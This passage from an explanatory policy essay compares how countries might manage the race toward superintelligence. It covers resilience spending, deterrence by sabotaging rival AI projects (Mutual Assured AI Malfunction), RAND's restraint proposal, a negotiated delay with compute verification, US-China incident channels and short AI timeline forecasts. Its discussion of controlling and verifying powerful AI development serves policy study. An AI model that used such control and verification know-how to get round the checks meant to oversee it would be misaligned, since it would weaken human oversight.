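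Many defences can reach poorer countries at little cost. A patch for a common operating system protects a clinic in Malawi as well as one in Munich, provided someone installs it. Open-weight models, DNA screening software and post-quantum standards are free too. Restricting models would also deprive poorer countries of tools they can adapt to their own languages and needs.

Skilled staff and trusted institutions are hard to copy from one country to another, so the resilience of rich countries does not show that a model is safe to release worldwide. Developers and their governments should consider the places least able to cope and help pay for defences there. Rich countries would benefit too, because an outbreak that starts in a country with poor hospitals can reach them within days.

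### Deterrence or restraint?

Where resilience is not enough, someone has to influence the countries that build the most powerful systems. Two American proposals differ over whether those countries should threaten or reassure each other.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose deterrence by sabotage. If one state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would disable the project, using anything from a covert cyberattack on a training run to a strike on a data centre. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between the great powers. To keep it stable, they want states to communicate their escalation steps clearly, make data centres more transparent and build them far from cities. They also want to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists.

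Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat to attack a rival's AI sites is credible. He argues that without using nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of these sites in the other's territory. Neither could be sure when its rival had become dangerous enough to attack, so a mistake could start a war. He adds that nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate, whereas this doctrine depends on threatening to strike first.

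Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, instead proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other's progress closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, they would make their societies resilient, so that neither feared sudden defeat. His plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, and he concedes that a single dramatic breakthrough could again tempt a country to strike.

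A dependent country has more to gain from Mazarr's approach, because it can build resilience but can't deter a superpower by threatening sabotage. Under the deterrence plan, any American data centres it hosts in return for access might also become targets.

### Limits, verification and shared warning

A dependent country can also support an agreement between the producing countries. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen et al., 2026) describes a scenario, offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan, published by the AI Futures Project, would also make all AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and rely on "mutually assured compute destruction", so it too involves a form of deterrence.

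Under the proposed deal, each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would verify the results. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an account of an interview with Kokotajlo, this is feasible because about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. The plan gives such a deal only a 5 to 20 per cent chance, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe even if it happens.

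Limits on computing power would fail if someone discovered a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Critics raised this in a forum debate about the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, and one wanted restrictions on sharing research. The project replied that its plan does try to slow progress in algorithms, and that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

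Dependent countries can help with verification in several ways. Those with large data centres can declare them and admit inspectors. Trading hubs such as Singapore can track chip shipments, and the Netherlands and Japan could sell chipmaking equipment only to buyers who accept checks. Countries with less to offer can still supply inspectors whom both superpowers might trust.

Sharing warnings about AI is politically easier than limiting its development. A few days before Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Campbell (2026, *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*) judged a sweeping slowdown unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the worst dangers. The two leaders then agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and to a channel for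 AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Other countries are not part of this channel, so they should ask Washington and Beijing to pass on any warning that concerns them.

### How much time does each approach assume?

The shortest prominent forecast leaves very little time to prepare. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as in the past, largely because of AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

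The same group's forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. By November, progress had overtaken their models. Even in the most aggressive model, a speed-up this large had less than a 4 per cent chance.

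In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), published on the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take recursive self-improvement seriously but are less convinced that it is close. When they tested AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The three researchers expect institutions to set the pace of change, and say resilience "must become central".

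| Approach | Time it assumes | What happens if that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience first (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Decades of gradual change | AI outpaces the defences, and open models make it harder to control |
| Restraint and resilience (Mazarr) | Many small steps, with serious incidents possible within months | A sudden lead makes the other side consider an attack |
| Deterrence (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Long enough for rivals to notice a dangerous project and stop it | The project succeeds before anyone acts |
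| Negotiated delay (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | A deal in time to prevent superintelligence in 2030 | Negotiators run out of time |

Kokotajlo helped write both the plan built around 2030 and the November forecast, which suggests there may be less time for a deal than the plan assumed.

As of early December 2026, the start of 2028 is only 13 months away. In that time a ministry can store model weights, test its backups and rehearse manual procedures, but it can't build a vaccine factory or replace all its old encryption. A country that takes the short forecast seriously should therefore begin with the defences it can finish within a year, and start pressing for international agreements now.
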